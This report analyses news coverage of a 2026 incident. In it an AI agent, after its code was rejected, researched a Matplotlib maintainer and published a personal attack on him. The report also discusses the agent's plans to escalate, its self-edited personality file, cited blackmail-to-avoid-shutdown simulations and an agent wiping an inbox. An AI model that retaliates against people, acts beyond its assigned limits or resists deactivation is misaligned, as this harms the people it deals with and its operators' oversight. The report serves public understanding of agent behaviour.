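# Press coverage of the MJ Rathbun incident and Stuart Russell's warning, February–March 2026

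## What happened at Matplotlib in February 2026

On 11 February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the software project Matplotlib. Shambaugh had just rejected code from the agent. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions over many steps, such as posting code or publishing web pages. News outlets covered the story within days, and several described the post as revenge or bullying. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, speaking in India, cited the incident as a sign that humans are losing control of AI. Most of the incident took place in public, on the code-hosting site GitHub and two blogs, so outsiders can follow much of it hour by hour.

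### Matplotlib and its rule on AI-written code

Matplotlib is a free library (a package of ready-made code) for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It dates from 2003 and has about 130 million downloads a month, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the first of four posts under that title. Anyone may propose a change to the code by submitting a pull request. A maintainer, often a volunteer like Shambaugh, then merges the change into the project or closes the request.

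By early 2026, according to Shambaugh, a surge of poor contributions from people using AI coding tools had made it hard for maintainers to keep up with reviews. Matplotlib responded by requiring a human to take responsibility for any new code and show that they understood it. The written policy was stricter about agents. On 23 February Matteo Golin (2026) copied it to the mailing list of another open-source project, NuttX, and proposed it as a model. In that copy, posting AI-generated content to the project through bots or agents is "strictly forbidden", and offenders risk a ban. People may use AI as an aid if they fully understand the result and can explain why it is right. Under such a policy, an agent that submits code by itself breaks the rules even if the code is good. Golin posted his copy twelve days after the incident, but it is consistent with what Shambaugh wrote at the time.

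### OpenClaw, SOUL.md and Moltbook

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under a different name, and it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026, less than two weeks before the incident. The user typically gives it instructions through a messaging app. A language model, either commercial or free to download, works out the steps, and the software carries them out. In *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, her annotated copy of a New York Times column, the journalist Elizabeth Spiers lists buying groceries, sorting email and haggling with a phone company's chatbot as everyday uses.

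Each OpenClaw agent has a plain-text file, SOUL.md, that sets its personality. The agent starts every session with no memory of the last one, so it has to read the file again each time. Both the agent and its operator, the person who sets it up and runs it, can edit the file. The default version contains the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and invites the agent to update the file as it goes. After some weeks, an agent may therefore be running on instructions that its operator never wrote or never read.

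Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026, is an internet forum where such agents post, comment and vote, and humans may only watch. In its first days the site could not check whether a poster was really an agent, and Spiers points out that some of the most human-sounding posts came from people prompting their bots. Shambaugh thought AI contributions became a different kind of problem when OpenClaw and Moltbook arrived, because people had previously pasted in chatbot output themselves, whereas agents were now contributing with nobody obviously behind them.

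### The pull request and why Shambaugh closed it

The agent picked issue 31130 from Matplotlib's public list of open issues. Shambaugh had written the issue himself, and it proposed a small speed improvement. In many places, Matplotlib used column_stack, a function from Python's numerical library NumPy that arranges lists of numbers as the columns of a table. This function is slow because it interleaves the numbers in memory. Another function, vstack, is faster because it copies each list whole, as a row. Turning the rows into columns afterwards takes almost no time because no numbers have to move in memory.

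On 10 February the GitHub account crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132 to make this change. (Crustaceans are a running joke among OpenClaw users, and the historical Mary Jane Rathbun was a Smithsonian zoologist who studied them.) MJ Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent's blog post from that day, describes the work in a calm, technical tone. The agent first wrote a script to replace all 52 uses of the function, across 20 files, but Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost immediately because the two methods give the same result only when the lists have matching shapes. The agent then cut the change back to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. In the post, it described its next step as waiting for a review.

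The agent claimed that its change cut the operation's running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, a difference of about seven millionths of a second.

Shambaugh closed the request without reviewing the code. In a short comment, he noted that the account's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". The blogger DeepakNess reproduces the comment in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*.

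The issue carried the label "Good first issue", which Matplotlib uses for easy tasks reserved for beginners. In his second post, Shambaugh explained that describing the problem, working out the solution and measuring the gain had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. He did it so that a newcomer could learn how the project works by doing a real but low-stakes task, with maintainers there to help. If an agent does the task, the newcomer loses that chance to learn, and the project gains no future contributor from it. Fuqua's *Agentic Smack Down* recounts a further reason that Tim Hoffmann, another core member of the project, gave in the discussion: agents "change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". An agent can produce a change quickly, but a volunteer still has to spend time checking it. A later edition of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* explicitly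 warns that the project will close AI-generated pull requests for these starter tasks.

The maintainers would not have merged the code anyway, because after more discussion they decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth the effort. They decided this after the rejection, so it cannot have been the reason for it, and they would presumably have given the same answer to a human beginner who had taken up the task. But it removes the basis for the agent's later complaint that Matplotlib had turned away a valuable improvement.

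### The hit piece, the second post and the apology

The agent commented on the same page about thirty minutes after the closure, according to DeepakNess. It linked to a new post on its blog and added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

The post, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh called it a hit piece, and most outlets adopted the term. Its main charge was that Shambaugh had discriminated by closing the request only because an AI had written it. It also accused him of hypocrisy because Matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him but refused one of 36%. It claimed that the agent's work had "threatened him" and made him wonder what his own value was if a machine could do the job, "so he lashed out" to protect "his little fiefdom". It ended by asking readers whether people like Shambaugh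 should decide who gets to contribute "based on prejudice".

The post was right that Shambaugh closed the request because an AI agent had sent it, and that nobody had assessed the code. But it dismissed the purpose of a starter task and had no evidence for its account of his state of mind. It also presented the code as the result of careful analysis, but the agent's own note of 10 February describes a blind replacement that broke the tests. Shambaugh also says that the post stated invented details as fact, and that the agent searched the wider internet for personal information, which it used to argue that he was "better than this".

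A second post followed, also dated 11 February. MJ Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026) is a sort of work log, and the best source for how the agent carried out the attack. According to the log, which includes the commands, it took two hours to go from submitting the code to what the agent calls a "full-on public battle". Using GitHub's command-line tool, the agent fetched Shambaugh's public profile and searched his past contributions to Matplotlib, where it found at least seven merged changes of the same kind. It wrote the hit piece, uploaded it to GitHub's free web hosting and posted the link under the closed request. The first link was faulty, according to the log, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again with the ending .html. Two copies of the link confirm this. The address that DeepakNess copied lacks the ending, and the one in a post by the developer Simon Willison (2026),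 who borrowed Shambaugh's title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, has it.

The log has a summary of the agent's actions, headed "Counterattack", and a list of lessons that includes "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It also lists plans for the agent to watch for Shambaugh's response, consider an appeal to the other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

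In a long reply on the pull request, Shambaugh called a public accusation of prejudice "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed" and said the agent could have asked for an explanation. He wrote that this kind of attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he preferred to wait and see how such a new situation developed.

The campaign went no further. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that MishTalk's *AI Bot Gets Mad at Human for Rejecting its Code* quotes at length, reported that the agent apologized "several hours later" for having been "inappropriate and personal". In a third post, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", the agent promised to read a project's policies before contributing and to focus on the work, not the people, but the hit piece stayed online.

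### From Shambaugh's account to the operator's statement

Shambaugh published his own account on Thursday 12 February, and it did more than the agent's post to bring the story to a wide audience. He thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to attack him. Willison linked to the account the same day and found the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent, but noted that commenters on the forum Hacker News doubted it and that an operator could easily have prompted all of it.

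The agent kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh charted its GitHub activity in his third post and found that it had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hit piece appeared eight hours into that period. The agent was still active the following week, and nobody had claimed ownership of it.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh's fourth post reports that the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in helping scientific software, and denied ordering the hit piece or reading it in advance. Outsiders cannot verify this denial. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record. The account was inactive by the day before he published the fourth post.

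### When the main reports appeared

Coverage written before the operator's statement could draw on the agent's posts, the GitHub record and Shambaugh's reading of them, but on nothing from the person who had set the agent running. The statement was probably published on 17 February, counting six days from the hit piece, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also places it in mid-February. It was public by 20 February at the latest, because Shambaugh's first post links to it and was last edited that day.

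The Wall Street Journal article "When AI Bots Start Bullying Humans, Even Silicon Valley Gets Rattled" appeared before the operator's statement. It refers to events on "Wednesday" and "this week", which places it between 11 and 14 February, and says it was unclear who, if anyone, had given the agent its mission. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026), a sceptical reply to such headlines, followed on 15 February, also before the statement. Spiers's column, "The Rise of the Bratty Machines", quotes the operator and dates the attack to "earlier this month", so it appeared in the second half of February. The Hard Fork podcast episode *The Pentagon vs. Anthropic + An A.I. Agent Slandered Me* (2026) told Shambaugh's story on 20 February, though it may have been recorded before the statement.

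The exact date of Russell's talk is uncertain. It came after the hit piece but may have come before the operator spoke up, so Russell may not have known the operator's version.

The timeline below uses US dates where the sources allow it. The closure and the hit piece both fall close to midnight. A report by The Register, listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, puts the rejection on Tuesday the 10th, and the agent's post is dated the 11th.

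| Date in 2026 | Event or report | What the writer could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | The agent opens pull request 31132 and blogs about it | |
| Night of 10–11 February | Shambaugh closes the request; the hit piece follows about half an hour later | |
| 11 February | The agent publishes its second post and, some hours later, the apology | |
| 11–14 February | Wall Street Journal article | The agent's posts and an interview with Shambaugh; no word from the operator |
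| 12 February | First posts by Shambaugh and Willison | The agent's posts and the GitHub record |
| By 13 February | Ars Technica publishes, then withdraws, an article with invented quotations | Shambaugh's first post |
| 15 February | Reply by the Internet Governance Project | The early coverage; no word from the operator |
| About 17 February, by the 20th at the latest | The operator's anonymous statement; the account falls silent | |
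| 20 February | Hard Fork episode | Shambaugh's story; possibly the operator's statement |
| Second half of February | New York Times column by Spiers | The operator's statement and the agent's SOUL.md |
| After 11 February, day uncertain | Russell's remarks in India | The hit piece; possibly the operator's statement |

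## "Revenge", "bullying" and "shaming": how news outlets described the agent

News outlets described the same blog post in very different terms. Some reported only that the agent had published it, others that the agent had tried to shame or bully Shambaugh, and a few that the agent was angry. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Acts, purposes and feelings

"Published", "wrote" and "accused" describe acts, which anyone could check because the post was on the public web. "Shame", "retaliate" and "bully" also tell readers what the act was for. "Angry", "disgruntled" and "bratty" describe feelings, which no GitHub record can confirm. Applying these feeling words to the agent is plainly anthropomorphism, which means describing a machine as if it had human feelings or motives. It is harder to say whether the words about purpose are anthropomorphic too, and much of the argument about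 the coverage concerns them.

Several outlets mainly described what the agent did. In Ars Technica's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, Edwards and Orland wrote in the second paragraph that an agent is "a software tool and not a person". Ars Technica soon withdrew the article over invented quotations, which do not affect the headline. The headline of The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* continues "so it wrote a hit piece". In *WTF*, on the German site Heise, Mossdorf used the phrase "publicly attacks". The title of The Australian's *Bot Shocks with Post Accusing Human of Hypocrisy and Prejudice* (2026) also describes an act. "Hit piece" is less neutral than the verbs beside it, though, because it means an article written to damage someone's reputation, so headlines that use it do include a purpose.

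Other outlets put the purpose in the verb. The headline of NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected* is one example. The British site The Register used the same verb with a hedge, in a headline that a user of a game developers' forum copied as the title of a thread, *AI agent seemingly tries to shame open source developer*. The verb in the headline of PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* is "retaliate", and the Wall Street Journal's is "bullying". Notebookcheck's *Revenge of the AI* goes a step further, because revenge usually involves resentment. (Some Indian reports used "revenge" too, but took it from Stuart Russell.)

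Some coverage explicitly attributed feelings to machines. *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, in Tom's Hardware, refers to a "disgruntled bot", and Spiers's New York Times column is titled "The Rise of the Bratty Machines". Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* mainly disputes the vocabulary used to describe the incident.

| Outlet | Country | Date in 2026 | Key words in the headline | Hedge |
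|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | US | 11–14 February | "Bullying", "rattled" | "Apparently autonomous", in the text only |
| Ars Technica, Edwards and Orland | US | 13 February | "Published a hit piece" | None in the headline |
| NDTV | India | 13 February | "Tries to publicly shame" | None in the headline |
| The Australian | Australia | 14 February | "Shocks", "accusing" | None in the headline |
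| The Register | UK | February | "Tries to shame" | "Seemingly" |
| The Decoder | Germany | Mid-February | "Wrote a hit piece" | None in the headline |
| Heise, Mossdorf | Germany | Mid-February | "Publicly attacks" | "Apparently", below the headline |
| Notebookcheck | Austria | 16 February | "Revenge", "personal attack" | "Reportedly", below the headline |
| PC Gamer | UK | Mid-February | "Retaliate", "angry" | Quotation marks round "angry" |
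| Gizmodo | US | About 17 February | "Cyberbullied" | Rejects the word |
| New York Times, Spiers | US | Second half of February | "Bratty" | None in the headline |
| Tom's Hardware | US | Some weeks after the event | "Rogue", "disgruntled" | Quotation marks round "hit piece" only |

Leaving Gizmodo aside, only The Register, PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware hedged in their headlines when attributing a purpose or feeling to the agent, and Tom's Hardware hedged "hit piece" but not "disgruntled". The hedges also express different doubts. The Journal's "apparently autonomous" concerns whether a human was behind the post, while PC Gamer's quotation marks concern whether the agent was really angry. "Seemingly" in The Register's headline could express either doubt.

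The Australian's article is behind a paywall, so people without a subscription saw only the title and a summary calling the case "an extraordinary example of online aggression by a bot", and would have missed any hedge further down. The paper may not have reached that judgement independently, because it probably reprinted or adapted the Journal's article under a new headline. The phrase "hypocrisy and prejudice" is also in the Journal's first sentence, and the summary shares "aggression" and "real-world harm" with the Journal's text.

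### What the Wall Street Journal reported

Critics singled out the Journal's article, "When AI Bots Start Bullying Humans, Even Silicon Valley Gets Rattled". Its reporters, Sam Schechner and Georgia Wells, began with Shambaugh waking up early on a Wednesday to find that a bot had attacked him in a blog post. In the passages that MishTalk reproduces, they call the post a "screed" and mention the bot's statement on its website that it had a "relentless drive" to fix problems in open-source software. They wrote that it was unclear who, if anyone, had given the bot this mission, or "why it became aggressive", and noted that people can program agents in many ways. They also reported the apology.

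Shambaugh said in an interview that, after his experience, the risk of rogue AIs threatening or blackmailing people was no longer theoretical. "Right now this is a baby version," he said, adding that he found it "incredibly concerning for the future". He was making a forecast about more capable agents, not describing the hit piece itself as blackmail. The agent had not asked him for money or threatened to reveal a secret.

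Of the twenty paragraphs that MishTalk reproduces, five are about this case. Two more connect it to a "rising wave of warnings" about AI, and the other thirteen are about something else:

- Some OpenAI employees were uneasy about a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, and the researcher Zoë Hitzig was leaving the company over its plan to introduce advertising.
- Meta and Google were defending a civil trial in California over whether their social media platforms harm users.
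- Vahid Kazemi, who had recently left Elon Musk's company xAI, expected layoffs in the software industry and said that with AI tools he could do the work of about 50 people.
- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that the most advanced ones could complete programming tasks that take an expert eight or even twelve hours.
- The entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote that his job no longer needed him for its technical work, and Hieu Pham of OpenAI wrote of feeling an "existential threat" from AI.
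- Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, feared that change might come too fast for society's checks to respond.

In a passage Gizmodo quotes, the full article also described a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude and other models were sometimes willing to blackmail people to avoid deactivation.

The article opens with the agent's attack, but its subject is general unease about AI. It presents the attack as part of the same trend as advertising in ChatGPT and layoffs among programmers, though these have little to do with an agent attacking a volunteer. The plurals in the headline, "AI Bots Start Bullying Humans", strengthen that impression, although the reporters had only one case of a bot attacking a person. The headline also omits the reporters' uncertainty about who was behind the bot, perhaps because editors usually write headlines.

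### How much of the vocabulary came from Shambaugh

Ben Stockton's story for Tom's Hardware came out late enough for a reader to complain underneath that the news was "a few weeks old", but nearly everything it reports about the case is in Shambaugh's first post. Stockton credits The Decoder for leading him to that post. He describes the agent's attack on Shambaugh's own contributions, quotes Shambaugh's view that this was the first case of its kind, and repeats his comparison with Anthropic's blackmail tests. For context, he adds that an OpenClaw agent had wiped the email inbox of a Meta AI executive. He finds the apology bizarre and expects "further rogue actions like this".

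Stockton doesn't mention the operator at all. By then the operator had explained how the agent was set up, and Shambaugh had linked to that account at the top of the post Stockton was using. The account might not have changed Stockton's mind, since the operator denied ordering the attack. But "rogue" means that an agent has escaped its operator's control, and readers could hardly judge whether this one had without knowing that it had an operator, who had told it to handle replies itself.

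Many of the key words in other reports also appear in Shambaugh's first post. He called the agent's text an "angry hit piece" and a "screed", and wrote that the agent had tried to "shame me into accepting its changes" and "attempted to bully its way into your software". He used "retaliate" in his second post, where he considered whether a human had told the agent to do so. PC Gamer and Notebookcheck, which both used the word, had read that post, and Notebookcheck lists Shambaugh's two posts as its only sources. Spiers's "bratty" resembles his remark to her in an interview that the agent was "like an angry toddler throwing a tantrum". "Revenge" and "disgruntled" seem to be the outlets' own words.

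An overlap in wording does not prove borrowing, and "shame" is an obvious word for a post of this kind. But Shambaugh did intend to influence how people told the story. In his third post, he writes that he spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his account "to establish a strong counter-narrative", so that the truth would smother the damage to his reputation. This was a sensible response to a public attack, and he thought it had worked. In his second post, he estimates that a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to the agent's blog instead of his own account or the full GitHub discussion. This is only his impression, and the people who commented under the two kinds of link may already have differed. If he is right, though, the choice of source had a large effect on whom readers blamed.

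Relying on Shambaugh was reasonable in itself. He quoted the agent at length and linked to its posts, so reporters could check his account. Mossdorf at Heise quotes the GitHub discussion and both sides' blogs. Shambaugh knew the project and the history of the pull request better than any reporter, but he had no special knowledge of whether the agent was angry.

Shambaugh wrote that watching young AI agents "get angry" was "funny, almost endearing", before adding that the right response was terror. PC Gamer's writer repeated the joke in more careful terms, describing agents that "pantomime getting heated". By his third post, Shambaugh was describing an agent "unburdened by an inner voice telling it right from wrong". On that view, the danger comes from the agent's lack of a conscience, and its anger hardly matters.

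### The case against the headlines

Stories about agents with secret wishes were already circulating before the hit piece. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune on 3 February, compared reports about Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, with an earlier scare about Facebook bots and their supposed "secret language". Some news accounts had suggested that agents on Moltbook wanted an encrypted channel where humans could not observe them. Fortune acknowledged in a caption that the platform might be risky, "but for different reasons".

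Gizmodo made a similar argument about MJ Rathbun, saying that a reader of the Journal's article could reasonably conclude that the agent had "cognition or even sentience, and a desire to hurt people". It pointed to the headline and to the phrase "unexpected AI aggression". The complaint is fair to the headline but less fair to the text, where the reporters allowed that a human might be behind the bot and never attributed a desire to it. "Aggressive" can describe conduct alone, as it does for driving and chess openings, but readers are likely to infer a motive when they see it in a headline about bullying.

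Gizmodo also had evidence that the other reports lack, a post called "Today's Topic" that appeared on the agent's blog before the attack with its blanks unfilled. One sentence has a slot for an "[interesting finding]", and the next explains how that finding changes the writer's thinking. Gizmodo inferred that the agent had been told to write as if routine bug fixes kept producing personal insights. It concluded that somebody had directed the agent to "churn out hyperbolic blog posts under tight constraints", and that a careless person was responsible.

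The operator's later statement, which Shambaugh quotes in his fourth post, partly supports this. The operator had told the agent to set up a website, "blog frequently" about its work and reflect on improvements, so writing in the first person was part of its job before Matplotlib rejected any of its code. But the statement does not support the "tight constraints". The operator said that most messages to the agent were five to ten words long, and that when it asked about a GitHub comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

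Gizmodo's objection was also about money. It estimated that Anthropic's safety work took up about half of the Journal's article, and noted that the company had just overtaken OpenAI in total venture funding. It compared Anthropic's published blackmail experiments to "little sci-fi horror stories that function as commercials for the company", because they present Anthropic as protecting the public from its own product. It advised readers to assume for now that stories of malevolent or "uncannily autonomous" AI might be exaggerated.

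The Internet Governance Project took the argument about incentives further, arguing that safety researchers design experiments to find machine autonomy and have a stake in finding it, much as a doctoral student needs a statistically significant result. It said that finding a murderous chatbot keeps the research funded and draws attention, whereas the finding that AI models are computing infrastructure that humans build and manage would never make a front page. It also said the Journal's reporters were passing on interpretations from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and "the AI Safety crowd", and cited as evidence the large picture of Amodei in the middle of the article.

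This might explain why an editor would want the story, but it explains the Shambaugh case itself poorly, because no laboratory had set it up. The Internet Governance Project asked whether the code had gone to a real project or a simulation, what Shambaugh's connection to Anthropic was, and whether anyone could see the blog post. When it published on 15 February, the pull request was already on a real project's page and the post was on the open web. Shambaugh had introduced himself as a volunteer at Matplotlib, and nothing in the record ties him to Anthropic. The Journal's reporters based their interpretation of the incident on their interview with him.

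A motive to exaggerate does not show that a description is false. The article reflects well on Anthropic, but an item about a researcher leaving OpenAI over advertising is hardly good publicity for the AI industry. Whether "revenge", "bullying" and "shaming" are accurate depends on what the agent did.

The Internet Governance Project also reasonably asked whether humans had told the agent to react angrily to a rejection. In its own reviews of laboratory research, it had found that apparent autonomy disappears once the instructions become public. If the operator's copy is genuine, the instructions in this case have become public. They don't order the agent to attack anyone who rejects code, but several lines make a combative reply less surprising.

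### A purpose without a feeling

The best reply to the critics is to attribute purposes to the agent but not feelings. A commentator's newsletter, *When Bots Byte Back*, does this. It says the bot could not understand that what it did was wrong, but was "executing a strategy" of attacking when blocked. The same passage describes the post as an attempt to embarrass Shambaugh into compliance.

People speak of simpler machines in this way all the time. When they say a chess program threatens a rook, they mean that its moves fit together as steps towards capturing the rook and that it will choose other moves if the rook gets away, not that it dislikes the rook. One can likewise ask whether the agent's actions fit together as steps towards some result, and whether it adjusted when a step failed.

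Rathbun's work log suggests that they did. The commands for looking up Shambaugh appear under the comment "Research the target", and the agent based its charge of hypocrisy on the results. It put the link to its post where he and the other maintainers would see it, and replaced the link when it didn't work. It listed "made it a permanent public record" among its completed tasks, and its next step was to check whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down". The replaced link and the plan to check for a reply are evidence that the post was not a random burst of hostile text.

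A language model wrote the log after the event, and a model that has produced a story about a battle will readily add headings such as "Counterattack". The labels are therefore weaker evidence than the acts. But much of the sequence does not depend on the log, because outsiders could see the post, the comment and the corrected link. The intent may also have been the operator's. If the operator secretly ordered the attack, then somebody did try to shame Shambaugh, but a headline that names only the AI leaves that person out.

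In a note added to her newsletter copy of the Times column, Spiers assumes "everyone gets that the bots don't have emotions or motives" and that they "endeavor" only in the sense of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The column itself did not include this note. It said that the agent had "endeavored to ruin the reputation" of a volunteer and referred to its "bratty wrath".

Spiers's point about emotions is reasonable, but her point about motives proves less than it seems to. The fact that the model works by predicting tokens does not settle whether its searches, publications and corrections are directed at a result. A chess program only does arithmetic, but it can still threaten a rook. Spiers may well be right that the agent has no motive in the sense of something it experiences, but "tries to shame" does not require that kind of motive.

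The agent's angry tone can be explained without assuming that it felt anger. SOUL.md, the file that set its personality, contained instructions to have strong opinions and "call things out". Another passage began "Don't stand down" and instructed the agent not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it and to push back when necessary. It is uncertain whether the operator or the agent wrote each of these lines, but the agent read them at the start of every session. A reader called Jeff, commenting under Shambaugh's fourth post, added that the program has no feelings to hurt and responds "the way it sees other responses on the internet". Language models learn from many online quarrels, so a message about exclusion, combined with instructions to push back, can easily prompt a similar response.

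Even the apology may not show remorse. According to the operator, the agent reported the negative reactions to its comment and was told "you should act more professional". If that message came before the apology, the change of tone followed an instruction. The operator's account does not establish the order, and a human might also have apologized after hearing this from a boss. But the calm technical post of 10 February, the attack and the apology are all consistent with a system that adapts its writing to its latest context.

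The agent may have felt something, but the tone of its posts is no evidence of that, because the same posts would be likely either way. The agent also mistakenly inferred feelings from text when it read insecurity and fear into Shambaugh's short comment closing a pull request.

### Which words hold up

"Published", "wrote" and "accused" are clearly accurate, and so is "attacks", since the post criticized Shambaugh's character as well as his decision. "Hit piece" implies that the post was meant to damage him, and the agent's log supports this. In it, the agent called its text "scathing" and a "takedown", and gave a permanent record as an aim.

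"Shame" also describes the post well, since to shame someone publicly is to expose their supposed faults so that others will think less of them. Shambaugh's fuller claim, that the agent wanted to shame him *into accepting its changes*, is slightly less certain. It is the natural reading of a post that complains about rejected code. But the plans in the agent's log do not include getting this pull request reopened, and the agent would consider appealing to the other maintainers only if the "gatekeeping" continued. It may have been aiming at future rejections as much as at this one.

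"Retaliate" is probably the most accurate of the words that imply a purpose. It means responding to someone's action by harming them, and it doesn't require emotion, as when governments retaliate against tariffs. The agent attacked the person who had closed its request about half an hour earlier, and gave the closure as its reason.

"Revenge" implies resentment, or satisfaction in getting even, and there is no evidence that the agent felt either. Notebookcheck's article is more cautious than its headline. The writer says the post "almost gave the impression" that the AI had taken offence and was seeking revenge, and reports that most Reddit users suspected a human was behind it.

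"Bullying" is harder to judge because the word has two uses. Shambaugh said the agent tried to bully *its way into* the software, meaning that it used pressure to get past a person who stood in the way. That is a fair description, with the same reservation about what the agent hoped to gain. The Journal's "bullying humans" suggests the more familiar sense, a stronger party tormenting a weaker one, usually more than once. The agent published the attack and a triumphant log on the same day, apologized within hours and did not go after Shambaugh again. It is also hard to say which side was stronger. Shambaugh could close the agent's requests, but the agent could publish a thousand words about him with almost no effort and had no reputation of its own to lose. Gizmodo's "a bit much" seems about right for this second sense.

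Words for feelings are justified only when they describe the text. An angry blog post is one written in an angry manner, whoever or whatever wrote it, so PC Gamer's headline would be justified even without the quotation marks. "Disgruntled bot" is not justified, because it describes the machine. "Bratty" is a borderline case, since it can mean just behaving like a spoiled child, but elsewhere in the column Spiers wrote of agents that "become angry", which is a claim about the agents themselves.

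It is hard to write about the case without words that imply purpose. Even Gizmodo, which argued against seeing a mind in the machine, wrote that the agent "feigns outrage" and that its post reads like "a feeble attempt at sliming a software engineer". Mossdorf handled this differently, writing that the rejection had apparently hurt the "feelings" of a "stochastic parrot", a critics' term for a language model that strings words together by probability without understanding them. He called the agent's manner a simulation of a sentient person but still objected to personal attacks on volunteers, "statistically fabricated or not".

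The Register's phrase "seemingly tries to shame" best fits the evidence available in mid-February. An agent can try to shame someone without feeling anything, and "seemingly" allows for the possibility that the agent was carrying out someone else's purpose.

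## Did the agent act on its own?

How far the agent acted on its own depends on what part a human played in the attack. Much of the coverage addressed this only with the word "autonomous". In the summary at the top of his first post, Shambaugh describes an agent that "autonomously wrote and published" the hit piece. Bruce Schneier copied the summary to his security blog on 19 February, in *Malicious AI* (2026). A reader replied that nobody could know whether the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt, the instructions it was working from. Willison treated autonomy as a matter of degree and found the agent "autonomous enough" to answer a rejection with a blog post.

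### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls the agent autonomous could mean any of these:

- A language model wrote the hit piece, not a person.
- No human asked for the attack, which makes it *uninstructed*.
- No human read the post before it went online.
- The agent set its own goals instead of pursuing someone else's.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. An operator could order an attack and let the model write all of it, or could give no order but read the draft and allow it to be published. An agent that attacks someone without orders may also just be doing its assigned job badly, like a salesman who lies to a customer without the boss's knowledge to make a sale.

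### The doubts of mid-February

Before the operator came forward, some writers did not accept Shambaugh's account at face value. In 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the reporter says they wrote to Shambaugh and to an address that seemed to belong to the Rathbun account, but heard back from neither. The reporter concluded that public information offered "no way of knowing" whether Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one. 404 Media had particular reason for caution because it had recently found a lot of human activity on Moltbook passing for impressive AI behaviour.

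*An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, a Pixel Envy blog post from the same days, calls the story "so extraordinary that it is irresponsible to take it at face value". The blogger thought somebody "desperate to make waves" might have constructed the whole affair, and expected it to turn out to be a mixture of generated text and human intervention. That could mean anything from an operator who dictated the attack to one who stepped in only now and then.

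Gizmodo doubted that the agent acted on its own because the agent's site had an unfilled blog template. But being told to keep a blog is different from being told to attack someone in it, and the sentences that Gizmodo quotes have blanks for a topic, a context and a main point, but none for a target. The template does suggest that nobody was checking what the agent published, since its brackets were left empty on a public website.

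404 Media was right that no outsider could settle the matter at that point. But its doubt combined two questions, and Shambaugh soon published data that largely answered one of them.

### What 59 hours of activity can prove

After a reader showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, he collected a fuller set of data and put it online for others to check. The account was active for 59 hours without a break, and the hit piece appeared 8 hours into that stretch. Shambaugh called this "good evidence" that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

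A chatbot normally waits for someone to type, but OpenClaw runs continuously in the background on its owner's machine, according to *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* also describes heartbeats, periodic wake-ups at which the agent can check email or start a task "even when no one is talking to it". Rathbun's operator later said that the agent had also set itself timed reminders to check for mentions on GitHub and respond to them. The agent could therefore have learned that Matplotlib had closed the pull request without a human telling it. It replied about half an hour later, which would fit a scheduled check, although the schedule isn't public.

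The record is strong evidence that software was doing the work. Hardly anyone could post at regular intervals for two and a half days without sleeping, and few would want to. The agent also produced its research and two long posts faster than a person could have by hand. Rathbun's work log lists mundane technical problems. The system couldn't find GitHub's command-line tool until the agent typed out its full location, and the agent filed its post in two different folders because it had confused two blogging systems. A person faking an agent could have invented these details, but that would have been an odd use of time.

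The same record is weak evidence about whether anyone asked for the attack. An operator can type an order in ten seconds, and a private message to the agent leaves no trace on GitHub. The chart would look the same if the operator had sent one message on Tuesday night and then gone to bed. Steady activity for 59 hours is far more likely if a machine was at work than if a person was typing, but it's about equally likely whether or not someone had told the machine to attack.

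Shambaugh has since said, in an interview with the Casualty Actuarial Society, that the hit piece took up only one or two of the 59 hours, and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time, though clearly not for all of it. The other 57 hours are poor evidence of whether the agent acted on its own during the one or two that matter.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to turn this kind of evidence into a formal test. For each agent on Moltbook, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average time between posts. An agent that posts every four hours almost to the minute scores near 0, while one that posts in bursts separated by long silences can score 2 or more. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as under human influence, reasoning that people prompt their agents at irregular times.

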